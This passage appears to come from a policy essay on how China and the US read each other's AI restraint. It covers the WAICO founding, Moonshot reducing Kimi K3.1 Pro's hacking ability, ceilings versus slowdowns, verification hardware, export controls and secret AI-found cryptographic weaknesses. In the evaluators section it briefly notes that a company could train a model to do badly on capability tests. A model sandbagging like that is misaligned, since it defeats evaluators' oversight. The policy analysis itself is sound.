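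The delay is hard to attribute to a shortage of money or chips, because the contracts that the Global Times had cited as proof of insincerity show that Anthropic had enormous computing power on order. A sceptic could argue that Anthropic needed the pause partly for overdue maintenance, since *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company used some of the time to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the pause and that the company was holding itself to a higher standard.

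China would have difficulty checking any of this. The evaluators Anthropic promised to admit could in principle confirm a delay, but Beijing would have to trust an American organization such as METR. Amodei also announced the delay only on the last day of November, the month pretraining was due to start. At least a month of the delay remained, so rivals had some time to look for signs of it and respond.

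### Hong Kong, 2 December

Two days after the second essay, Chinese AI experts debated the slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong, according to a South China Morning Post report that Kanchwala and Faisal both relay. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said "development is paramount". He opposed restrictions that would hold back AI because of "one concern or another".

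Gao co-wrote the 2021 paper that called rapid self-improvement "inevitably" catastrophic without countermeasures. In Hong Kong he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals. Amodei proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement in his second essay, so the two men want to restrict some of the same systems. They disagree about whether to slow the most advanced work in general.

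Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, came closer to questioning motives. He wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI, rather than powerful figures with vested interests. His model was civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. The comparison helps Amodei more than Gong may have intended, since regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. According to Faisal, Amodei's second essay proposed both a 60-to-90-day wait before companies deploy new capabilities and a US safety body that could block dangerous advances.

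Faisal calls the debate a direct response to the two November essays. The timing fits, but Gao's argument was also the established party view that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and he could have made it at any time since 2023. The reported objections in Hong Kong dealt less with American hegemony and more with China's need to develop than those made in September. The six-week delay might have reduced suspicion, but a more likely reason is that academics at an international forum speak differently from commentators in the Global Times.

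If Gao's view is typical of senior advisers, China might not join a slowdown even if American companies made a more convincing sacrifice. Better evidence of goodwill can counter the accusation that a slowdown is meant to lock in a lead, but Gao's reported objection would apply even if he completely trusted the people proposing it.

Chinese state media did not treat the disagreement as a victory over the Americans. Xinhua's report, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), covered the speeches on trustworthy AI and international cooperation but left out the dispute over slowing down. At the forum, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that the companies building the strongest models might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set. Gong wanted Beijing and Washington to use their incident mechanism, beginning with a shared definition of an AI accident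 and a list of the incidents each side must report.

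## How Washington reads Chinese restraint and safety proposals

Chinese critics had two reasons to distrust the September call. It came from a rival, and it asked China to slow down while it was behind. American reactions to Chinese proposals can help tell these reasons apart, because the United States is ahead. If suspicion comes mainly from being asked to slow down while behind, Americans should be fairly relaxed about Beijing's proposals, but if it comes from rivalry, they should be suspicious too.

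If Washington reacted calmly to Chinese restraint and safety proposals, that would be strong evidence against rivalry as the explanation for suspicion of a rival's restraint. A suspicious reaction would be harder to interpret. The leading power has its own reason to dislike general rules, since any limit on the strongest systems binds it first.

### An action plan and a new organization

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to the Carnegie Endowment, the plan had 13 points on topics including safety, data centres and data standards, while the proposal for the organization had few practical details. Neither included a call to stop training stronger models, so they don't show how Washington would respond if China stopped training them.

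Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among them and notes that the organization sits outside the UN system. Sceptics can point out that China's 2023 initiative had supported creating an AI body within the UN framework, but China set up a separate one with headquarters in Shanghai. It did so just after the UN had brought all 193 member states to Geneva for its first dialogue on AI governance (Brookings, 2026). However, China may simply have wanted faster results than 193 governments can produce, and the UN secretary-general attended the signing.

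Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar, described WAICO in an August article as part of a vision of AI as a global public good, and contrasted this with an approach built on export controls and alliances. The article appeared in English in a China Daily publication, so it was part of the effort to persuade foreigners.

### A government that rejects everyone's rules

The Trump administration had rejected global AI governance before WAICO existed. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States "totally" rejected it, according to New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*. He said he objected to bureaucracy and centralized control. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that in June a senior State Department official also opposed global standards but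 saw some benefit in working with other countries on particular harms.

These statements are weak evidence of how officials judge Chinese motives, because they would rule out a global regulator no matter which country proposed it. The same administration then agreed with Beijing in September on a dialogue and a mechanism for reporting AI incidents. It apparently objected more to international bodies with authority over AI than to talking to China.

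### Standards and market share

Analysts outside the government have been more specific. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that Chinese proposals would help Chinese companies sell AI abroad. Both work at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and Fedasiuk used to advise the State Department on relations with China.

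The argument starts from Chinese domestic law. Under a standard called TC260-003, developers sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and cannot use the source if more than 5% of the sample (200 items) contains "illegal and negative" information. That category includes much that the Communist Party finds politically inconvenient. Other rules require developers to register their algorithms and label AI-generated content. If a third country copied these rules, Chinese models would already comply. An American company would have to build a special version, accept the censorship or stay out of the market.

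Wong and Fedasiuk expect the rules to spread in three ways. China files proposals with international standards bodies, 505 of them in 2025, many on AI and the internet. It signs regional agreements, including one with Southeast Asian countries for an AI safety network. Its companies also build data centres and telecom networks abroad, and a ministry that buys Chinese equipment may find it easiest to adopt Chinese regulations as well.

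The commercial part of this argument is persuasive. A company gains when other countries adopt rules it already follows, whatever the purpose of those rules. The evidence that countries are copying Chinese censorship is much weaker. Wong and Fedasiuk mention joint AI standards that China announced with Laos and Cambodia, and the translation of Chinese standards for use in Southeast Asia, but they name no country that has adopted the training-data test. They also connect the test to China's international proposals mainly through shared language, such as respect for national sovereignty and "high-quality" data.

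Even if the rules did spread, that would not prove China proposed them for commercial reasons, because regulators tend to recommend the rules they know. The American drafters of 1946 also wrote a plan that favoured their own country while believing it would work. Wong and Fedasiuk concede that the United States shares some aims of Chinese regulation, such as keeping AI away from bioterrorists.

Others saw WAICO as a diplomatic move. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Fortune (2026) that it could be viewed as an answer to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) treated Xi's July speech as part of a contest for soft power. Britain, a US ally whose analysts are hardly neutral, produced a similar reading. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) concluded that China wanted to set the rules as its models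 caught up. A contribution to a collection by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, was more balanced. It said that Chinese governance principles might spread along with cheap Chinese models and divide the world further, but that WAICO could also improve safety testing of those models, some of which are easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than Western ones.

### Two accounts of a Capitol Hill panel

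On 29 April 2026, Yi Zeng and Xue Lan, both leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared by video on a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted on Capitol Hill. Wong and Fedasiuk describe the event as part of China's diplomatic offensive and say the two experts were "touting China's contributions to AI safety and cooperation".

MIRI, the American organization that wants an international halt to superintelligence, cites the same panel as a sign that China might cooperate. In the remarks it quotes, Zeng said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence from posing a catastrophic risk, Xue called existing agreements on AI fragmented and less effective than they should be, and neither promoted anything Chinese.

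Both accounts are selective, but both can be right. Zeng had signed the 2023 pause letter and said six months was too short, so he is unlikely to have invented his fears for a senator. Beijing could still benefit from having a sincere scientist speak in Washington. American analysts who ask only whether such experts serve Chinese interests will not learn whether the experts' warnings are correct or whether China would act on them.

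### What Chinese experts and officials say at home

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that three prominent Chinese researchers were unlikely to be talking about safety to deceive foreigners, because they often did so where foreigners were unlikely to hear them. Most of the statements it draws on were in Chinese, and many came from speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. The statements mainly influenced Chinese opinion.

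The argument is good, though it rules out only one motive. The three scientists had others:

- Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 letter and has written about superhuman machines since 2015. He later said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear. His academy has produced little safety research.
- Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. His laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.
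- Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines that were still rudimentary. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security.

Of these, Zhou's position is the most credible, because his laboratory uses staff time and computing power for safety that it could have used to build stronger models. Giving a speech takes almost no resources. Some experts may also enjoy being seen as visionaries, a possibility mentioned in the essay. And because American researchers translate Chinese speeches, a well-known scientist can no longer assume that only a domestic audience will hear them.

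MIRI's July 2026 memo has the opposite weakness. Many of the people it cites have authority, but nearly all were addressing foreigners. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Xi agreed with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. MIRI favours an international treaty and chose statements that make one look possible, without setting them beside Chinese statements that development comes first.

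The official statements quoted in the memo also support rules, monitoring and international institutions, but they do not offer to stop or slow the training of stronger models. An American sceptic could accept every quotation and still doubt that China would join a slowdown. The sceptic could add that a country in second place has good reason to condemn a race.

The most useful evidence would be Chinese officials talking to each other about losing control of AI. The Chinese Communist Party's July 2024 call for a system to oversee AI safety comes closest, because the leaders addressed it to their own bureaucracy, but the Chinese word for safety also covers political security.

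### Moonshot cuts its model's hacking ability

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot disclosed, when announcing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, that it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking, an action outsiders could weigh against such talk. The company did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

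*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested two versions on recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux. Each version received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code of the attacker's choosing. The version trained with the security data succeeded on 90.5% of tasks, and the release version on 81.0%.

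The released model fails Moonshot's hacking test about twice as often as it would have without the cut, but it is still a capable hacker. Its predecessor, K3, scored 33.3% on the same test, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The new training would have raised the score to 90.5%, and Moonshot gave up about a sixth of that gain by releasing a model that scored 81.0%. The cut put the model behind DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test and which it would otherwise have beaten.

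These percentages probably don't show how often a model would succeed against real targets. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when American and British government institutes tested K3 in July, it failed to run arbitrary code on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded on 20 on average. K3 ran arbitrary code a third of the time on Moonshot's test, but Moonshot may have set easier tasks or given more help.

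It is hard to say how much the cut hurt Moonshot. Some customers, including companies that want to check their own software for flaws, lost their reason to choose the model. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on a test of programming agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so the model seems to have kept its main selling point.

Moonshot also had reasons other than caution to remove the training data. A week before the announcement, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that find vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have removed the data before that draft appeared, though it may have known what was coming. It was also under American pressure, because the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. A company in that position might make a modest cut to avoid trouble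 with either government.

Once a model's weights are public, anyone, including foreigners, can measure how well it hacks. But nobody outside Moonshot can test the version that scored 90.5%, so outsiders have only the company's word for how much hacking ability it gave up. Users can also retrain published weights, and some may try to restore that ability.

Technical readers abroad gave Moonshot cautious credit. Maier, a German computer scientist, valued the rare comparison of a model with and without the cut, but thought the result was more modest than Moonshot's framing suggested. Lambert (2026) discussed the release with the AI evaluator Florian Brand in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*. They described a mixed reaction, much of it about whether the model was as good as its benchmark scores suggested. US officials seem to have made no public comment on the cut.

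Z.ai, another Chinese company, also delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 because of the risk of hacking. By October the Chinese government was drafting controls on AI hacking tools, so an earlier American reading of its policy now needs revising. After K3 came out in July, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* had inferred from Xi's support for open-source AI that Beijing saw no meaningful risk in current frontier models.

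### Rivalry or position

American analysts were suspicious of Chinese proposals even though China was not ahead at the frontier and had not asked the United States to freeze. This gives some support to rivalry as an explanation, because the prospect of being frozen in second place can't be the only source of suspicion.

But China leads in open-weight models, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes an investor who expects open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. Wong and Fedasiuk worry most about this part of the market, where cheap Chinese models could entrench Chinese standards. Their complaint is close to the lock-in reading, but with China as the country locking in a lead. Americans may be suspicious because China is a rival, or because its proposals would help it where it is already strong, and the WAICO case doesn't show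 which.

Wong and Fedasiuk also complain about European Union rules, which they blame for delaying Apple and Meta products, and they describe neither the Chinese nor the European approach as friendly to American companies. Since Europe is mostly an ally, that objection comes from commercial cost rather than rivalry. But they warn of an "offensive" and of a foreign party's political preferences inside AI systems only when they discuss the Chinese rules. Some of that difference comes from rivalry, and some is a reasonable response to censorship that European law does not require.

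Moonshot's cut drew less suspicion than WAICO did, perhaps because Moonshot asked nothing of anyone. The cut was also much smaller in importance, and the people who judged it were mostly engineers rather than specialists in geopolitics. A better test would compare how Americans react to a Chinese offer to cap the size of training runs and to the same offer from a country such as Japan. If they objected equally to both, their position would explain the objection. If they objected mainly to the Chinese offer, the reason could be reactive devaluation or a well-founded doubt that China would comply, and only inspections could settle that doubt.

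## Whether a frontrunner's restraint can escape the suspicion of seeking advantage

Inspectors could verify whether a country had kept to a cap on training runs, but not why. A state that wanted dominance could keep to the cap for years while it waited for its rival to relax. It could make any other concession for the same reason, so a determined sceptic can always say that no act of restraint proves goodwill.

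The sceptic is right that restraint cannot prove sincerity. In the example with three types of leader, even an advantage-seeker would give up its whole lead if it valued the rival's trust more. But a rival can respond without proof. Suppose China puts the chance that American leaders are sincere at 0.2. If China matched a small American step, it would gain 2 if they are sincere and lose 1 if they aren't, so matching is worthwhile when the chance of sincerity is above one third. An act that sincere leaders are three times as likely to perform would raise that chance to 0.43. China would then be right to match the step, even though it would still think deceit more likely than not.

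### A leader that wants safety and its lead

A harder objection is that the three types can overlap. Amodei's plan for a slowdown that would preserve the American lead suggests that one person can both fear AI and be determined to stay ahead. A frontrunner with both motives could pass any test of sincerity about the danger, even showing Beijing its most alarming test results, and still choose the form of restraint that required the smallest sacrifice. Better evidence of its motives wouldn't help, because China would already understand that it wanted to stay ahead and would object to that.

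China would then do better to judge the agreement by its effects, both if everyone complied and if the United States withdrew halfway through. The Baruch Plan would have left the Soviet Union vulnerable in the second case, because the Soviets would have revealed their uranium before the Americans gave up any bombs.

### Freezes, equal slowdowns and ceilings

Suppose the leader stands at 100 on a capability scale and the follower at 85, and each gains 10 points a year. The follower is 15 points behind, so it reaches any given level a year and a half after the leader.

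A freeze keeps the gap at 15 points for as long as it lasts. Halving both speeds also keeps the gap at 15 points, but it doubles the follower's lag in time to three years, even though it sounds fairer than a freeze.

This matters if some ability, such as fully automated AI research, arrives at a particular level, say 120. At full speed, the leader gets there after two years and has the ability to itself for a year and a half. At half speed, it gets there after four years and has the ability to itself for three. The follower gains two years of warning, which has some value, but the leader's monopoly lasts twice as long. A Chinese negotiator who rejected an equal slowdown for this reason would have understood the terms correctly.

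If both sides accept a ceiling of 110, the leader reaches it after one year and has to stop while the follower is at 95. The follower catches up 2.5 years after the start. The leader therefore cannot use the agreement to stay ahead, and both sides avoid the danger if it lies above 110.

### A follower that copies the leader

All this assumes that the follower's progress doesn't depend on the leader's. Suppose instead that the follower gets half of its 10 points a year from its own research and half from copying the leader, and that its gains from copying shrink in proportion when the leader slows down.

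| Arrangement | Time for an independent follower to draw level | Time if half its progress comes from copying |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Never, while it lasts | Never, while it lasts |
| Both at half speed | Never, while it lasts | Never, while it lasts |
| Common ceiling of 110 | 2.5 years | 4 years |
| Leader alone at half speed | 3 years | 6 years |
| Leader alone stops | 1.5 years | 3 years |

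A unilateral slowdown now slows both sides, so the leader gives up less of its lead. If it stops for a year, it loses 5 points of its 15-point lead instead of 10. That loss is a third of the lead instead of two thirds, which is below the 60% that separated a cautious leader from an advantage-seeker in the earlier example. Because the halt is now safer for the leader, it is weaker evidence of goodwill.

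Several American writers argued in the summer of 2026 that China, the real follower, does copy the leader. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates the American lead in raw capabilities at four to eight months, but expects China to need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies distil American models and use algorithms Americans discovered. If both countries were moving at the same speed before the halt, these figures imply that China would slow to between a third and two thirds of its former pace.

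mtslive's *America First*, a newsletter essay, points to a tension in the usual American case against slowing down. People who say that Chinese laboratories live off American models often also say that China would race ahead if America paused. The essay asks whether slowing US models alone might slow everyone, with no treaty. It admits that this is speculation, resting mostly on "a few interesting tweets", and grants that Chinese teams invented techniques that US laboratories now use. It also proposes the statistic that would help most, the share of each foreign model's ability that comes from American ones.

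The US government's own statements show the same tension. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI and two other agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of copying American models on an industrial scale. On the same day, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If the agencies are right, a Chinese refusal to pause is less dangerous than Bessent implied.

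Beijing's position is awkward too. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning answered that Chinese AI was the result of "high-level technological self-reliance". An official who believes that should see an American slowdown as a large sacrifice.

But China can't judge American motives just by knowing how much the United States actually loses by slowing down. How much the slowdown reveals about those motives depends on what American officials expected to lose when they acted. If they think that China copies the United States, they expect to lose little, and the slowdown is weak evidence of their motives even if they are wrong about China.

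The advocates also give Beijing reasons for suspicion. AI Futures Project notes that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. It adds that slowing down while improving security against theft might leave the United States with a larger lead once AI reaches superhuman ability. mtslive imagines US laboratories slowing the release of new abilities more than their internal work, which would preserve their lead. These points are sensible ones to make to Americans worried about China, but a Chinese reader would see in them a slowdown designed to hold China back.

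If the copying argument is correct, Washington could ignore Chinese suspicion for a while. AI Futures Project thinks domestic pacing can provide at most a year or so of extra time if China doesn't regulate its own companies, while international agreements could provide years and perhaps decades. China's interpretation of American restraint therefore matters again for any delay beyond the first year.

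### Comparing the forms of restraint

| Form | Cost to the leader | Gain to the rival | Visibility | Reversibility | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral slowdown | Part of the lead; less if the rival copies | Time to catch up | Low without inspection | High | Weakness or manoeuvre if brief; goodwill if long |
| Common ceiling | The whole lead, in time | Equality at the limit | Moderate, with inspection | Moderate | Fairer than a freeze, with doubts about the level |
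| Embedded outside evaluators | Some secrecy | Little, unless they publish | Low abroad | High | A domestic American matter |
| Mutual verification | Some secrecy, and money | Knowledge of what the leader is doing | High | Moderate; knowledge stays | Serious intent, or spying |
| Shared safety research | Low | Safer models, perhaps better ones | High | None once published | Harmless and mildly friendly |
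| Eased export controls | High | Computing power | High | Low for chips sold, high for chips rented | Goodwill, or weakness after pressure |
| Withheld findings | Low | Some protection from criminals | Very low | High | Concealment |

No form of restraint does well on every criterion. The measures a leader can take most easily reveal the least about its motives. Easing export controls would reveal a good deal, but it is hard to reverse.

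In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models and keeps this regulation secret. American companies bear the cost of these decisions, but the decisions can't reassure Beijing if it doesn't know about them.

### Slowing down alone or under a ceiling

Opponents of a unilateral slowdown say that the rival will use the time to overtake the leader. Supporters reply that the leader can watch the rival's progress and resume before it catches up. That reply is persuasive in Washington, but it weakens the signal to the rival, because a leader that plans to resume at the last moment never gives up first place. The leader could address this by stating in advance how much of its lead it was willing to lose. If it promised not to resume until the gap had fallen from 15 points to 5, and kept the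 promise, the rival would have gained 10 points whatever the leader's motive was.

A rival may also worry about what happens when a ceiling ends. IFP, an American think tank, puts the US advantage in AI computing power at about ten to one. Two countries could be level at 110, and the one with ten times the chips would pull ahead again as soon as the limit lifted. AI Futures Project calls such unused computing power "dry tinder" because it could fuel a very fast advance if an agreement collapsed. The rival therefore has reason to ask for limits on chips as well as models, or for a ceiling that rises in small steps with notice before each one.

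Someone also has to measure how close each side is to the limit, and a company could train its model to do badly on the tests. AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks and having AI auditors review the company's research, but a rival would want its own people to repeat the checks.

### Evaluators and verification

AI Futures Project describes limits that evaluators inside a company could measure. One proposal would require a laboratory to use at least 70% of its computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Another would let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. A foreign government would learn more from figures like these than from a company's assurance that it takes safety seriously.

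Chinese state media have asked for something close to American evaluators, which weakens the obvious objection that Beijing has no reason to believe them. In the post that called for keeping security threats separate from competition, the state broadcaster also argued that Washington should investigate its own companies and "subject them to third-party audits" before asking China to restrict models. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes the post.

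The Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, replies that the United States has mostly met this demand. It notes that state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and that Illinois will require independent audits. It also points out that the administration has restricted American releases while exempting Chinese open-weight models from its framework for approving new models. This last point is strong, since the rules currently bind US companies more tightly than Chinese ones. But "mostly" is generous, because the Illinois audits don't begin until January 2028 and the federal framework is secret. Publishing the framework would do Washington little harm and would answer part of the Chinese complaint.

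Mutual verification would let each side check the other directly. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says equipment might confirm, for example, that a set of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones. Amodo builds such equipment, so it has an interest in the idea. Its pilot system uses network taps, devices that record the data passing between machines, on a rack of Nvidia chips. Inspectors can then rerun a sample of the recorded work to see whether they get the same result. IFP compares this to tax audits, which deter cheating without anyone examining every receipt.

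Power meters are a cheaper way to check whether chips are training a model. Training makes thousands of chips draw power in large, coordinated peaks, while running finished models tends to use less power and draw it more evenly. An operator might disguise one as the other, at some cost, and nobody yet knows how well the method would work against a determined attempt.

Critics of verification fear either that inspectors will learn too much or that they will miss a secret data centre. The first problem has a reasonable technical answer: the two sides can agree on a few narrow claims to check and keep model weights, customer data and everything else closed. The second is harder, because equipment in a declared data centre can't detect an undeclared one. IFP would have intelligence agencies look for undeclared sites using satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales, much as they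 have helped to verify nuclear treaties.

IFP also concedes that foreign governments may trust verification tools less if the US government helps to develop them, but it thinks speed matters more. That may be a mistake, because a tool that Beijing refuses to accept saves no time. Chinese engineers could test prototypes from the start without seeing any company's models.

### Safety research and export controls

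The Center for American Progress wants the American and Chinese governments to declare that the latest research on keeping AI under control should be public. It thinks the United States might gain from publishing even if China didn't publish, because Chinese companies could build the methods into open-weight models used around the world. Americans would be safer if those models were less likely to misbehave.

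The worry about sharing safety methods with a rival is that they also make models more capable. Sheehan suggests weighing each method's safety gain against its capability gain. If a method makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, the United States should want even an adversary to have it. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to judge, since explaining how to test for an ability can come close to explaining how to build it. Where that risk is too great, Sheehan suggests the two sides discuss only their general approach to testing.

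Sharing such research is unlikely to impress a sceptic in Beijing, because the leading power benefits too. But it eases one Chinese grievance, that Americans use safety as a reason to withhold things from others.

Easing export controls would do much more to change Beijing's mind, but there is a serious case against it. IFP calculates that US and allied equipment gives the United States a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI computing power. The advantage in access to computing power is only tenfold because of approved chip sales, smuggling, production by foreign foundries for Chinese front companies, and Chinese companies renting American chips abroad. Even that smaller advantage gives the United States a lead of about eight months.

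IFP estimates that tighter controls could raise the advantage above a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. Stopping distillation could add about seven more months, though that figure comes from the US industry. In the best case, the lead would exceed two years, and companies could then move computing power from building stronger models to making them safe. The two measures reinforce each other, because a company with fewer chips has to train smaller models, and smaller models learn less from a large American one.

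This argument is weak because nobody has to use the extra time for caution. Trump wanted the lead without the slowdown, and a company with a two-year lead might use it to gain a third year. The controls would affect Beijing immediately, while it could only hope that the caution would follow. Congress could make the argument more believable by putting the controls and the slowdown in one law, so that the tighter controls would lapse if the laboratories continued at full speed.

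Washington could also make concessions short of selling China the best chips, such as promising not to tighten controls during a slowdown. That promise would be a real sacrifice, since by IFP's own figures Washington would give up several months of possible extra lead.

The United States could also allow Chinese companies to rent computing power in places where inspectors can watch. The owner of a chip can cut off a renter but cannot recall the chip after selling it. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand, so Chinese companies evidently value such access. Washington did the opposite in November, when it extended controls to remote use. Beijing might also refuse an arrangement that the Americans could switch off.

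Sheehan opposes any such bargain on the grounds that safety work done as a favour to another country will be half-hearted. This is persuasive for research and testing, where effort is hard to measure. It is less persuasive for a ceiling on training runs, because a government can keep its laboratories under the limit even if it does so grudgingly.

### The December 2026 cryptography findings

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption,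 which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies restricted access to the findings and kept the methods and exact dates secret. They announced no pause in the research and argued that slowing legitimate work wouldn't stop adversaries from finding similar weaknesses.

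According to VandeHei, the administration had asked the laboratories to pause this work, but it is unclear whether all of them did. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work and use it to break codes. 凤凰网科技's *美政府、科技巨头为何紧急呼吁升级加密？* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Financial Times, adds that OpenAI's head of research had warned staff in November not to use internal models on such problems without permission.

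Officials in Beijing could easily see this as an attempt to gain an advantage. The United States knows of weaknesses in systems that other countries use, and it has shared them with the NSA, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Chinese security officials were already worried about US models. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though he did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

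One reporter, Hu Dingkun, covered the story for Science and Technology Daily. On 13 October the newspaper reported a cryptographer's observation that none of the more than 700 mathematics papers OpenAI had just released contained a breakthrough in cryptography. The article raised the possibility of deliberate concealment and quoted an engineer who compared the situation to the 1940s, when important discoveries in nuclear physics stopped appearing in print. On 2 December the newspaper asked whether the companies would have disclosed anything without leaks, and how to keep AI from becoming a "secret weapon" that some countries use to break others' codes.

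By 7 December, Science and Technology Daily had taken a milder tone. It compared disclosure to telling a gravely ill patient the truth, since too much detail could cause panic or help criminals and too little could feed rumours. It criticized American vagueness but treated the dilemma as one for all governments. The agencies and companies had meanwhile admitted that the findings existed, which may have softened the tone. Because the coverage came from a single reporter, the change could also reflect mood or editing. Another Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *尚未公开的密码学突破，让美国国家安全局紧急拉闸* (2026), dealt mostly with technical questions, such as which algorithm was at risk.

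The public warning is the best evidence against the secret-weapon theory, because a government that mainly wanted to read other countries' messages would hardly tell the world to change its encryption. The replacement standards are public, so Chinese banks can adopt them or similar Chinese ones. But American networks will have a head start, and any foreign system that is slow to change stays exposed to whoever knows the weakness. The NSA briefed Britain's cyber security agency, which confirmed that the finding was new and valid, but nobody has reported a similar briefing for Beijing.

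Secrecy was probably right in this case, but it can't show goodwill, because a government protecting the public and a government protecting a code-breaking advantage would both want it. They would differ over when to end it. If the companies promised to publish the methods by a fixed date, after most users had time to switch, that would limit how long the advantage could last. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, so a date soon after that might be feasible for them, though much of the older equipment elsewhere will take longer.

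Researchers can also prove that they have a result without revealing it. Google and its co-authors did this in March 2026 with a paper on breaking the cryptography behind digital currencies. Such a proof would end speculation about what the companies had found, but it would not show that they or the NSA were refraining from using it. One of that paper's authors later cited the episode as an example of US government censorship.

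Withholding also protects less as other countries' models improve. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in proposed Chinese encryption standards. The proposals were experimental and some had ordinary software errors, so the result doesn't show that Chinese models could repeat the American discoveries, but it does make it risky to assume that they can't.

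A prior agreement might have changed how the secrecy looked. Months earlier, IFP had listed an efficient AI-designed attack on widely used encryption as an example of a threshold that could trigger limits on AI research. The December findings seem to fall short of that, but if both governments had already agreed to restrict and report discoveries like them, Beijing could have seen the American secrecy as compliance with a rule that also bound China. The incident mechanism announced in September would have been a natural place for such a rule.

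### Safety in parallel

Sheehan's proposal for each country to reduce its own risks, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", avoids much of the suspicion because neither country would have to stay behind. Officials and scientists would still compare threats and testing methods.

Sheehan hopes the talks will build confidence in the other side's understanding of the risks, even without trust in its intentions. If Chinese officials say they take a risk very seriously, the Americans can't rely on the statement. But competence is harder to fake than concern, so after a day of technical questions the Americans will usually know whether anyone on the Chinese side has thought hard about the problem and built something to deal with it.

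Self-interest can give a rival good reason to care about a frontrunner's restraint. The Center for American Progress argues that the Chinese Communist Party, whose first aim is to stay in power, should fear an uncontrolled AI that spreads chaos across China. The party probably thinks it controls its own laboratories, and worries more that an American company will rush out a model under pressure from investors. It would then want to know about American safeguards even if it distrusted American motives.

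The Center for American Progress proposed that American officials open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and take questions. If Chinese engineers can reproduce the failure in their own models, they don't have to decide whether the Americans are sincere about the danger, as they would with a promise of restraint. They might still reject a slowdown, but they would be arguing about the risk and the terms.

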